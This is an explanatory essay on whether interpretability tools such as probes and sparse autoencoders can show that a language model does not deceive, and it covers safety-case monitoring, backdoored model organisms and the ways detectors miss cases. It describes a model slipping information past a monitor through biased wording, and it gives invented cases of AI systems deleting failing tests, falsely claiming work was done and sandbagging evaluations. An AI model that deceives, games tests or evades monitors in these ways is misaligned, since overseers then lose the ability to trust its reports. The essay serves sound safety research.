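# Safety arguments that assume a single detectable mechanism for each dangerous behaviour

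## The argument from an absent feature to a safe model

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained model while it works. It matters for safety because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may be able to tell the test from real use and answer differently afterwards. Researchers who could read the internal activity behind deception would not have to rely on the model's answers. Some researchers have therefore proposed, with varying confidence, versions of the argument that a model will not deceive if a search of its internal activity finds no sign of deception.

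When such a search does not detect the internal sign of a behaviour, the result is a negative finding. On its own, this finding applies only to the detector used and the inputs tested. Drawing a conclusion about the model requires further premises. The most demanding is the single-mechanism assumption, that every instance of the behaviour in the model runs through one internal mechanism with a detectable sign. A mechanism here means the parts of a system and their interactions that together produce a behaviour. Deception here means strategic deception, which is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, so simply getting a date wrong does not count.

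### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model takes in text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to produce the next token. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of activations, whose strength researchers can measure, increase or reduce to zero. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as that the text is in French or that a piece of code contains a bug.

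Much of the field works on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states it carefully: each feature has its own direction, and the activations at any moment are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. The best-known evidence comes from models that turn words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near the numbers for "queen". What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the one that treats a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (a single activation). They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

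In real language models, single neurons rarely correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In the smallest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a middle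 condition in the same toy model, in which the directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out.

When features overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues pointed out the consequence for safety. If a researcher compares a model's activations on a new input with its activations on known examples of deception, superposition can make the two look alike for reasons unrelated to deception.

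The simplest detector is a probe, a classifier trained on activations to tell two kinds of case apart. Suppose a network had only three activations (real ones have thousands), and a researcher recorded them over a batch of honest answers and a batch of deceptive ones. The honest answers average (1, 2, 0.5) and the deceptive ones (3, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (2, −1, 0), so the probe's score for any answer is twice the first activation minus the second, and the third is ignored. The average honest answer scores 0 and the average deceptive answer scores 5, so the researcher sets the threshold halfway, at 2.5. A new answer with activations (2.5, 1, 4) scores 4, and the probe flags it. But a deceptive answer of a kind missing from the batch, with activations (1, 2, 9), scores 0, the same as the average honest answer, because whatever produced the deception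 affected only the third activation, which the probe ignores.

Researchers often grade detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags at a given threshold. Both measures depend on which cases are in the test, and a detector with a high AUC can still systematically miss some cases. For example, a detector has an AUC of 0.975 if it ranks 95 of every 100 deceptive answers above all the honest ones and does no better than chance on the other five. Those five may all involve one way of deceiving that the detector cannot distinguish from honesty.

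A probe can work without having found the mechanism. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers, which reliably contain a dog head detector. The layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on those layers will find a good "dog head" direction by combining these correlates of a dog head, although the network itself has not yet combined them.

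### Dictionaries, interventions and planted faults

A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to find. A sparse autoencoder does not, which is why it has attracted people who want to search a model for dangers they cannot illustrate in advance. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of directions:

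x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that direction is active on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the distance between the sum and the original activations, and the total size of the f's. The second penalty drives most of the f's to zero, so a few active directions account for each input. The directions come without names, so researchers read the passages that activate a direction most strongly and guess what it stands for, or have another language model guess.

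In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. On a typical token, fewer than 300 items were active, and their sum recovered at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent outside the dictionary. Some items responded to text about treacherous turns, secrecy, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these, since a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

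They also checked whether the concept was present when a feature fired. For the features they examined closely, it usually was, at least when the feature fired strongly. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present, and the argument from an absent feature depends on that reliability.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour by ablation, which removes the direction from the activations, or by steering, which adds more of it. In the three-activation example, ablating the probe's direction from the flagged answer changes (2.5, 1, 4) to (0.9, 1.8, 4) and lowers the score from 4 to 0. Steering the original activations by one unit of the direction gives (4.5, 0, 4), with a score of 9. If the model stops deceiving after the ablation, the direction played some causal part in the deception.

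When Templeton and colleagues raised the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, they told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it claimed it had. Raising a feature for internal conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. They also tried to steer the model with simple probes, built by subtraction from the few examples that had led them to the features, but in most cases the probe directions failed to change the behaviour as expected.

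To test whether these methods catch dangerous models, researchers need dangerous models to try them on. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. The fault may be a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know what a working method should detect.

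### The five premises

With these tools in hand, the argument from a negative finding to a safe model can be written out in full.

1. The behaviour is one kind of thing for the purpose of the search. A word such as "deception" picks out a class of acts that it makes sense to look for together.
2. All instances of the behaviour in the model run through one mechanism, and that mechanism has a detectable sign.
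3. The detector picks up that sign wherever it occurs, in deployment as well as in testing.
4. The detector stayed silent.
5. The list of behaviours searched for is complete.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that the model does not have a particular dangerous behaviour, such as deception. If the model had deceived someone, the deception would have run through the mechanism and produced its sign (premise 2), and the detector would have picked up that sign (premise 3). The detector found no sign (premise 4), so the model did not deceive anyone. Concluding that the model is safe requires repeating this argument for every dangerous behaviour and assuming that the list of those behaviours is complete (premise 5).

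The logic is valid, so any weakness lies in the premises. Running the detector establishes only premise 4, and only for the prompts tested. A detector that did not fire on ten thousand test prompts could still fire on others. For the conclusion to cover deployment, developers must either keep running the detector there or show that the test prompts were representative of deployment.

Researchers might search a dictionary of features and find none for deception, or they might find one and observe that it stays inactive. The first finding is hard to take seriously for a modern language model, which has been trained on many stories about liars and needs a way to represent what liars do. Most serious versions of the argument use the second.

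Premise 2 can look more secure than it is, because it resembles a claim that nobody would dispute. Every deceptive act by a model has some mechanism: the act came out of the network, so something in the network produced it. Written with x for deceptive acts and m for mechanisms, this is

for every x there is an m such that m produced x.

Premise 2 reverses the order of the quantifiers:

there is an m such that, for every x, m produced x.

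Every deceptive act by a neural network must have a cause somewhere in the network, but it does not follow that all such acts share one cause. Fires in a city have no single common cause either, so an inspector who has found the wiring sound has not ruled out a fire. The mistake is easy to make with neural networks because every number in them can be inspected, which makes it easy to assume that one well-aimed search would find the cause of any deception.

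A weaker version of premise 2 allows several mechanisms, each with its own detector. The argument still holds if every deceptive act uses at least one mechanism on the list. But this requires showing that the list is complete, and the detectors finding nothing cannot show that, because they would also find nothing if the model used a mechanism missing from the list.

### Finding one case and ruling out all of them

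The same detector can be very useful for showing that a model deceives and nearly useless for showing that it does not. To show that a model deceives, a researcher needs only one case where the detector fires and the conversation confirms the deception. The conclusion holds even if the model has other ways of deceiving or the detector missed many other cases. Premise 1 is the only premise it needs, and only to establish that this particular act counts as deception.

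Suppose a detector catches only 20 per cent of deceptive acts. If its misses are independent and a model deceives twenty times, the chance that it catches at least one act is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99 per cent. But the detector might instead catch every act that runs through one mechanism and none that runs through another. It could still catch 20 per cent of deceptive acts across many models, but it would never catch a model that uses only the second mechanism, however many times that model deceived. Such a detector is useful for finding examples of deception, but it cannot rule deception out, because a model may use the mechanism it misses.

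Success at finding faults is therefore little evidence that a method can rule them out. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes an exercise in which a "red team" planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. The blue teams knew there was a fault to find, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does not know whether there is one and has to judge when it is reasonable to stop looking.

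### Who has proposed the argument, and how firmly

The idea of checking every feature for safety comes from a closing discussion in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive or manipulate, but they thought it unclear how anyone could show this. The most promising approach they saw was to identify every feature in the network and then make claims about the whole set. If each neuron stood for one feature, a researcher could list the features by going through the neurons. Superposition prevents this, and they called any method for listing all the features despite it a "solution to superposition".

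In a footnote, they qualified the argument that their proposal seems to invite. A full list of features would make it easy to report that there is no "deceptive behavior" feature, they wrote, but this "isn't quite what we want", because a model that has to represent the world will also represent unsavoury behaviour. They suggested a subtler claim, that none of the deceptive-behaviour features takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). So even in the earliest proposal they set aside the simplest form of the inference, and they referred to deceptive-behaviour features in the plural.

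The list of features has proved hard to get. Some researchers hoped to train models with no superposition, so that each neuron would stand for one thing. Bricken and colleagues tried this for language models and concluded that it does not work. A small calculation shows why, using a single neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

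The remaining option is to extract a dictionary of features after training, but nobody knows how large a complete one would be. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that getting all the features in all layers with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. Amodei speaks of over 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion or more concepts in even a small model. The 30 million figure is generous, because about 65 per cent of the items in the largest dictionary never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The labels are also not always as precise as they look. According to *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had interpreted as "God" might fire on any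 vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

Olah, who also worked on the toy-models paper, restated the ambition a year later. For safety, he wrote, researchers want to make claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance over a known range of inputs, but the worry here is about the worst case on inputs that nobody has tried. He suggested that the problem would be easier if perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but said it is very unclear how to capture "deliberate". If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to enumerate over it to make claims about all of a model's behaviour. He called this a vague and highly speculative idea, with a significant chance of not working.

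Amodei wrote for a wider public and sounded more hopeful, but he hoped for something weaker than the full argument claims. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" for AI models, a check-up with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such tests to become a key part of how developers release their most capable models, and said his company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "Most" and "high probability" allow for missed problems. So does the medical comparison, since a clear scan makes a doctor less suspicious but doesn't prove that the patient is healthy. Amodei was describing where he hoped the tools were going, and did not claim that a clean scan would already justify releasing a model.

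Some people have nonetheless held the stronger reading. According to the post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, people commonly argue that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. Its author admits to having held this view before rejecting it. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith argues that the enumerate-and-check strategy rests on too strong a belief about features.

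### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

The most detailed version of this argument dates from 2024, when Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In the sketches, a developer has a model that may be capable of causing a catastrophe and of undermining the tests meant to reveal this. The developer must rule out three forms of sabotage: harming the organisation that uses the model, hiding abilities or motives until deployment, and subverting the procedures that oversee AI systems. In the first sketch, the developer tries to do this by looking inside the model.

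All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary, and the author asks readers to assume an optimistic view of how the experiments will turn out. The post gives the author's own views and does not commit the company to anything. The author concludes that none of the three sketches fully succeeds. The sketch is still valuable because it sets out, step by step, what a developer would have to do.

To choose which features to monitor, the imagined developers train feature dictionaries on every layer of the model and make a long list of human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that is too limited to be a deception risk itself labels the learned features, and the developers select those that match the list. They add features that activate when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave. They then review the candidates by hand and sort them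 into two groups. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may fire occasionally without much harm. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should fire so rarely in innocent use that a single activation justifies ending the session.

Next, the developers monitor the model in use. Any activation of a high-concern feature shuts the session down, and researchers study the transcript if the user's agreement allows it. After more than a handful of activations, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. They also test whether the model behaves well only when observed. They run the same test twice, with one preamble describing it as a pre-deployment test and the other describing an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Each time, they steer features related to truth so that the model treats the preamble as true. In the imagined results,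 the model scores no better when "unmonitored", never takes an opportunity to misbehave, and shows no difference in its features of concern. The developers keep these features out of training throughout, since training against a detector could teach the model to avoid setting it off.

The argument has little value unless the detectors work, and most of the imagined evidence is meant to show that they do. The developers build three model organisms to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. In all three, some of the features of concern activate in every instance of misbehaviour and stay inactive in situations believed to be benign, and switching those features off is enough to prevent the harm.

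To guard against gaps in the dictionary, the developers estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor reliably and how many repetitions the dictionary needs to learn a feature. If the figures were 200 and 50, a quarter of the training data would contain about 50 of the backdoor examples, enough for a dictionary trained on it to learn the backdoor. The author expects a deliberate backdoor to need fewer examples than a fault that arises naturally, so a dictionary that can learn planted backdoors should also learn natural faults.

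In the last test, a red team tries to build a model that misbehaves in some specific context without being detected. The team knows the whole procedure but not the particular features, and it must explain how such a model could plausibly arise from training. A blue team then runs the full procedure and, in the imagined results, catches every model the red team built.

Set against the five premises, the steps fall out as follows.

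| Premise | What the sketch offers in support |
|---|---|
| 1. The behaviour is one kind of thing | The developers write down concepts such as deception and malign planning and look for features that match each |
| 2. One mechanism with a detectable sign | Features of concern activate in every misdeed of three model organisms, and switching them off prevents the harm |
| 3. The detector works everywhere | The dictionary has seen enough data to learn a backdoor, training never touches the features, and the blue team wins every game |
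| 4. The detector stayed silent | High-concern features stay inactive in use, and features of concern do not differ between "test" and "unmonitored" conditions |
| 5. The list is complete | The developers make an extensive effort to list concepts relevant to sabotage |

Premise 5 has the least support, though the conclusion covers only sabotage, not the model's safety in general. A separate filter on the model's outputs deals with overt misuse, such as instructions for weapons.

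Premise 2 claims that seriously concerning reasoning does not take place through processes that leave the high-concern features inactive. This does not require the features to be real parts of the model's reasoning, and the author disclaims any belief that they are. Bricken and colleagues had been similarly agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features. The claim can therefore be tested without a theory of how the model thinks, but it is still universal, and the main direct evidence that features of concern cause the harm comes from three model organisms. The sketch does not need a single mechanism, since it can use a set of several features, but all dangerous reasoning must activate at least one of them. The author concedes under limitations that the approach probably works in practice only if a consistent set of feature directions, or of circuits, explains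 the model's reasoning well, and nobody knew to what extent that was true.

The author lists several other reasons the detector might not catch the sign everywhere. The dictionary may lack the relevant feature, and the calculation meant to rule this out could require an unreasonable number of samples. Representations might also shift during a long conversation, until the model can reason strategically in a way that the learned features no longer detect. Real misalignment may also arise through mechanisms unlike those researchers used to build the model organisms, in which case success on the organisms is less reassuring. The red-blue game has the same weakness, since good organisms are hard to make and repeated rounds against a small stock of them would tune the blue team's methods to that stock. The criterion for winning is also unclear. If the red team wins once and the blue team then improves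 its procedure and wins every later round, the developers would have to decide whether that counts as a pass.

The remaining limits concern what a feature means. A feature for intent to carry out a harmful plan will probably fire when the model writes a story about Voldemort, and that case may be hard to separate cleanly from one where the model is considering such a plan itself. There may be no set of features that is both inactive in innocent use and sufficient to catch the dangerous cases. The author adds that a feature may be harmful or harmless depending on the circuit it is part of, a difficulty Elhage and colleagues had raised in their footnote two years earlier. If so, the developers would have to replace some of the feature-based steps with methods that track circuits.

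## What counts as one behaviour

The developers in Anthropic's sketch start by listing words such as "deception" and looking for features that match. Which features match depends on what the word means, and people use "deception" in at least three ways.

### By effect, by assertion and by aim

In the broadest sense, a model deceives when its actions cause someone to form a false belief. In a narrower sense, it deceives when it states something it believes is false. Deception can also be defined by the model's aim, so that a model deceives when it acts as it does because of the belief this will cause in someone else. An ordinary successful lie meets all three definitions, so the differences are easy to overlook.

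Philosophers' definitions combine the conditions in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This requires assertion and aim, but the lie need not succeed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard view of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief, which requires aim and effect but no false statement. So a researcher who trains a detector on lies and calls it a deception detector is treating two slightly different behaviours as one.

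The encyclopedia's examples show that a statement can meet some of the conditions and not others. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before, so she is trying to mislead John without saying anything false. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" says something false without trying to mislead, if both of them understand it as a polite way of saying that the moment is inconvenient.

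Judging by effect and judging by assertion can give different answers. Someone who passes on a false report about enemy weapons by honest mistake misleads his listeners without saying anything he disbelieves. When Sophie says that she got no homework today and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has asserted a falsehood without misleading Nicole. Judging by effect and judging by aim also give different answers about the weapons report, because the speaker didn't mean to mislead anyone. They differ again in Sartre's story *The Wall*, where a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to the cemetery to look for his comrade, who he thinks is hiding elsewhere. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the interrogators end up with a true belief.

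Effect on the user is a poor criterion for deception for anyone planning to search a model's activations. A model could give two users the same answer, with the same activations, and mislead only one of them because the other knows better. No detector inside the model could tell the two cases apart. Williams and colleagues make a related point about definitions on which a model deceives if it persistently gives answers that users predictably misread. These definitions avoid the question of whether models have beliefs and intentions, but the hope of detecting deception from the inside depends on a richer definition that includes internal states. The remaining criteria, assertion and aim, require researchers to establish what the model takes to be true or what it is trying to do.

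### Levels of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a deception detector, because they cannot confidently label cases as deceptive or honest. To show why, Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986.

Passive deception is the lowest level. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect isn't doing anything and cannot stop. Conditioned deception responds to the situation, though an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain it. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just the same when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier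 explanation. Smith and colleagues put in this class a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, since it is probably producing a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

Tactical deception, the highest level, is acting because of the effect on someone else's state of mind. A poker player who bluffs would play differently if she thought her opponent would call. Another example is a model that deliberately does badly on an evaluation because it has worked out that this makes its deployment more likely.

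Smith and colleagues want detectors for the tactical level only, because developers can measure a habit such as flattery from a model's behaviour and train it away, whereas a model that deceives tactically might work against those methods. But a transcript rarely shows which level produced it. In their example, a model was trained by trial and reward to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The researchers who built it had biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned a reward, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor.

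That looks like a scheme to hide something, but it could equally be a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, with no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues guess that it is a reflex, given how narrow the training was, but think only further investigation could tell. This would involve changing the prompt in small ways to see how the summaries change, as with the sceptical owner. If the summaries stayed just as slanted after the model learned that nobody was monitoring them, that would be evidence for a reflex.

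The same doubt applies to model organisms, including the three in Anthropic's sketch. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs, and Smith and colleagues suspect that many models with planted backdoors deceive only at the conditioned level. They see no reason to assume that reflexive and tactical deception have much in common internally, so a perfect detector for one might miss the other.

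### Role-play and changed beliefs

AI assistants are mostly trained to be honest, so researchers who need examples of deception often put the models in fictional scenarios. One prompt from MASK, a published honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest. But a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to fool the reader, and the descriptions of posture and voice suggest that the model was treating the prompt as a writing exercise.

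To test this, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in deployment. All but the small Gemma model rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the question itself invites suspicion, and a model may not otherwise consider whether a scenario is real.

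Instructions can also produce something that looks like deception. In an early version of another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma often picked a wrong letter, as if to deceive him for a good cause, but then explained that it was deliberately obstructing him. Smith and colleagues read this as a compromise between refusing and obeying the format, though they allow that a more capable model might have kept quiet and deceived him.

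Prompts can apparently change what a model believes as well. Smith and colleagues tried to elicit lies about identity by telling Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Getting it to call itself Gemini again took long interrogation with convincing evidence, or something close to a jailbreak. After a MASK scenario, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough, and this also worked when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that stating outright that it was Qwen probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have mislabelled it as a lie.

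The underlying difficulty is working out what a language model believes. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals, because observers have a good idea what animals want. If a dog wants food but ignores a cupboard with food in it, it probably doesn't know the food is there. But a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In a pure conversation, researchers also have no actions to compare with the model's words. They have more evidence when a model edits files or makes purchases.

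Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever its motive, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. The model that gives Alice wrong answers may have the right ones stored, or its training may have taught it that her name changes which answer is right. Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. But if researchers rely on written reasoning alone, they will label deception as honesty whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, and a detector tested on those labels may have learned only to recognise talk about deceiving.

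### Six transcripts, three sets of labels

Disagreements over labels are common. In one MASK scenario, the model works for a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model said they did, but made up a claim that the animals stayed in areas completely separate from the sanctuary. MASK checks a single proposition, here whether the staff knew, so it labelled the answer honest. A second language model that rated the whole transcript called it deceptive. Smith and colleagues generally found low agreement between the two methods, and they often sided with the whole-transcript rating after reading the disputed transcripts themselves.

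The table below applies the three definitions to six invented transcripts. It stipulates what the model took to be true and why it answered as it did, which no researcher would know for certain.

| Transcript | Effect | Assertion | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Museum hours.** The model gives opening hours that were correct when it was trained and have since changed. The visitor believes them. | Yes | No | No |
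| **Deleted tests.** A coding model deletes two failing tests and reports, truthfully, that every test in the suite passes, so that its supervisor will think the code works. She does. | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Test run.** The model claims to have run the tests, which it hasn't, to win approval. The supervisor has the log open and doesn't believe it. | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Alice.** By trained reflex, the model gives Alice the wrong date for a battle, although it has the right one stored. She believes it. | Yes | Yes | No |
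| **Vault guard.** In a story the user asked for, the model plays a guard who says the vault is full. The story has already emptied it. | No | Yes | No |
| **Refund.** The model tells a customer that it has issued his refund, which it hasn't, so that he will end the chat. He believes it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four cases are deception under the effect definition, four under the assertion definition and three under the aim definition, but the refund is the only case on which all three agree. The labels also depend on whether a line in a novel counts as a statement. The table follows the encyclopedia in counting it as one; a reader who disagrees would change the vault guard's "yes" to "no".

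Suppose that each definition had a perfect detector. For effect, this would have to be something like a survey of users. If an audit covered only the museum hours and the deleted tests, the assertion detector would correctly find no deception, since the model said nothing it took to be false, but the supervisor would still have approved code that fails its tests. In an audit of the museum hours, Alice and the vault guard, the aim detector would find nothing because the model never chose its words in order to mislead anyone, but Alice would still have the wrong date. In an audit of the test run and the vault guard, the effect detector would find that nobody was misled. It would miss the attempt in the test run, which failed only because the supervisor was looking at the log.

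All three audits report "no deception found", and none of the detectors has made an error. A developer worried about scheming models presumably wants to know whether the model aims to deceive. It is easier to find out whether the model states falsehoods, because falsehoods are easier to produce on demand than schemes are, but a model can conceal that it deleted tests without saying anything false. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and running the falsehood detector on its answers. This is only a partial remedy, because the supervisor has to think of asking whether the model deleted any tests. If she does ask, the model has to admit it, refuse to answer or state a falsehood.

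### What belongs to the mechanism

How a behaviour is defined also determines which mechanism researchers are looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out the view, which philosophers of science now broadly share, that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that a part belongs to it if it is relevant to that phenomenon. An earlier edition of the entry gives the example of a car, which has separate mechanisms for braking, propulsion and playing music. The loudspeakers belong only to the mechanism for playing music, but nobody could work that out by studying the loudspeakers alone.

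If the phenomenon is a language model stating known falsehoods, the mechanism includes whatever stores the correct date of the battle and whatever makes the output differ from it. If the phenomenon is acting to produce a belief, the mechanism must include something that tracks what the supervisor will conclude from the test report. The mechanism that gives Alice the wrong date need not include this. If the phenomenon is people ending up misled, part of the mechanism is the user's trust, which is outside the network. "Every instance of deception runs through one mechanism" is therefore a different claim under each of the three definitions, and evidence for one claim may not count towards the others. Once researchers have fixed the description of the behaviour, experiments can settle what produces it.

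### Lumping and splitting

Perhaps researchers could work the other way round, looking for mechanisms inside the model first and then grouping acts by the mechanism behind them. This resembles the homeostatic property cluster view, a popular account of natural kinds, which treats a kind as a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher of science Craver, examines how far such mechanisms can settle disputes about classification. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog essay on the paper, quotes his two rules, which are to split a cluster if more than one mechanism explains it and to lump two supposedly distinct kinds together if one mechanism explains both. In a well-known example of splitting, researchers stopped treating memory as one thing after studies of patients such as Henry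 Molaison showed that conscious recall of facts and events depends on structures in the medial temporal lobe, while other kinds of memory depend on other structures.

Craver objects that the rules cannot be applied without human decisions about which mechanisms define the kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. The decision about types weakens the argument from a negative finding the most. The refund, the test run and Alice are all instances of one mechanism if it is described very abstractly, as in "the model has the truth stored and outputs something else", but each might have its own if the description specifies particular activations in particular layers. Craver holds that the right degree of abstraction depends on what people want to do with the classification, not on anything in the world. Here people want a detector, which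 needs a common pattern in the activations, and a description abstract enough to cover all the cases may not correspond to any such pattern.

If researchers divide "deception" each time they find a second mechanism, premise 2 becomes true by definition, because each resulting kind has only one mechanism. But the developer then needs a separate negative finding for each kind, including any that nobody has discovered yet, so the argument depends on premise 5, that the list is complete, instead of premise 2.

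Classifying behaviours by mechanism can also group together behaviours that a developer needs to distinguish. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each make a model withhold information. One makes it hide its malicious capabilities from regulators, one makes it suppress the home addresses of public figures, and one makes it send a user with sharp chest pain to emergency care instead of giving a diagnosis. They suggest that standard methods might flag all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism. A detector built on that mechanism would fire constantly in ordinary, desirable use.

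*In Response to Craver* defends the cluster view by arguing that several mechanisms usually work together to sustain a kind. This may save the view as a theory of kinds, but it doesn't support premise 2, because deception could be a natural kind and still have several mechanisms.

### A category for practical purposes

An engineer may reply that "deception" is a good enough name for the acts developers want to prevent, and that they can search for it without deciding whether those acts form a natural kind. Psychiatry already works this way to some extent. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* describes an approach, implicit in the profession's diagnostic manuals, that defines useful classes and sets aside whether disorders are "real". Patients grouped under one of these practical kinds do not have to share a causal process.

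This is a good enough defence of premise 1, which claims only that it makes sense to look for the acts together. A shared reason to prevent them is enough for that. With a practical category and a clear labelling rule, developers can assemble test cases, compare detectors, and act when a detector fires on a transcript that fits the rule. They can also draw the boundary where it suits them, as Smith and colleagues do when they leave flattery to behavioural testing and use detectors for tactical deception.

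A negative finding needs more than that, because it extends from the cases researchers have examined to the ones they haven't. "Poison" is also a practical category, one that usefully groups substances that harm people in chemically unrelated ways. But a toxicologist who finds no arsenic in a meal has not shown that the meal is safe to eat, and a laboratory that tests for forty substances will list the forty in its report. If acts of deception have in common only that developers want to prevent them, then finding a sign in every tested example is not, by itself, a reason to expect it in an untested one. Developers might find a reason in experiments showing that a detector trained on one sort of deception also catches others, or in test cases that fairly represent what the model will do in deployment. Until they do, their report should list the kinds of deception they tested for.

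## How one behaviour can have several mechanisms, or none of its own

If all deception in a model ran through one mechanism, as premise 2 claims, developers would have reason to expect a detector that works on tested cases to work on untested ones. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar claim since the 1960s, that each kind of mental state corresponds to one kind of brain state. Most came to reject it, arguing that different physical states can play the same role in the mind.

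### Multiple realisation

Multiple realisability is the idea that one kind of mental state can take different physical forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

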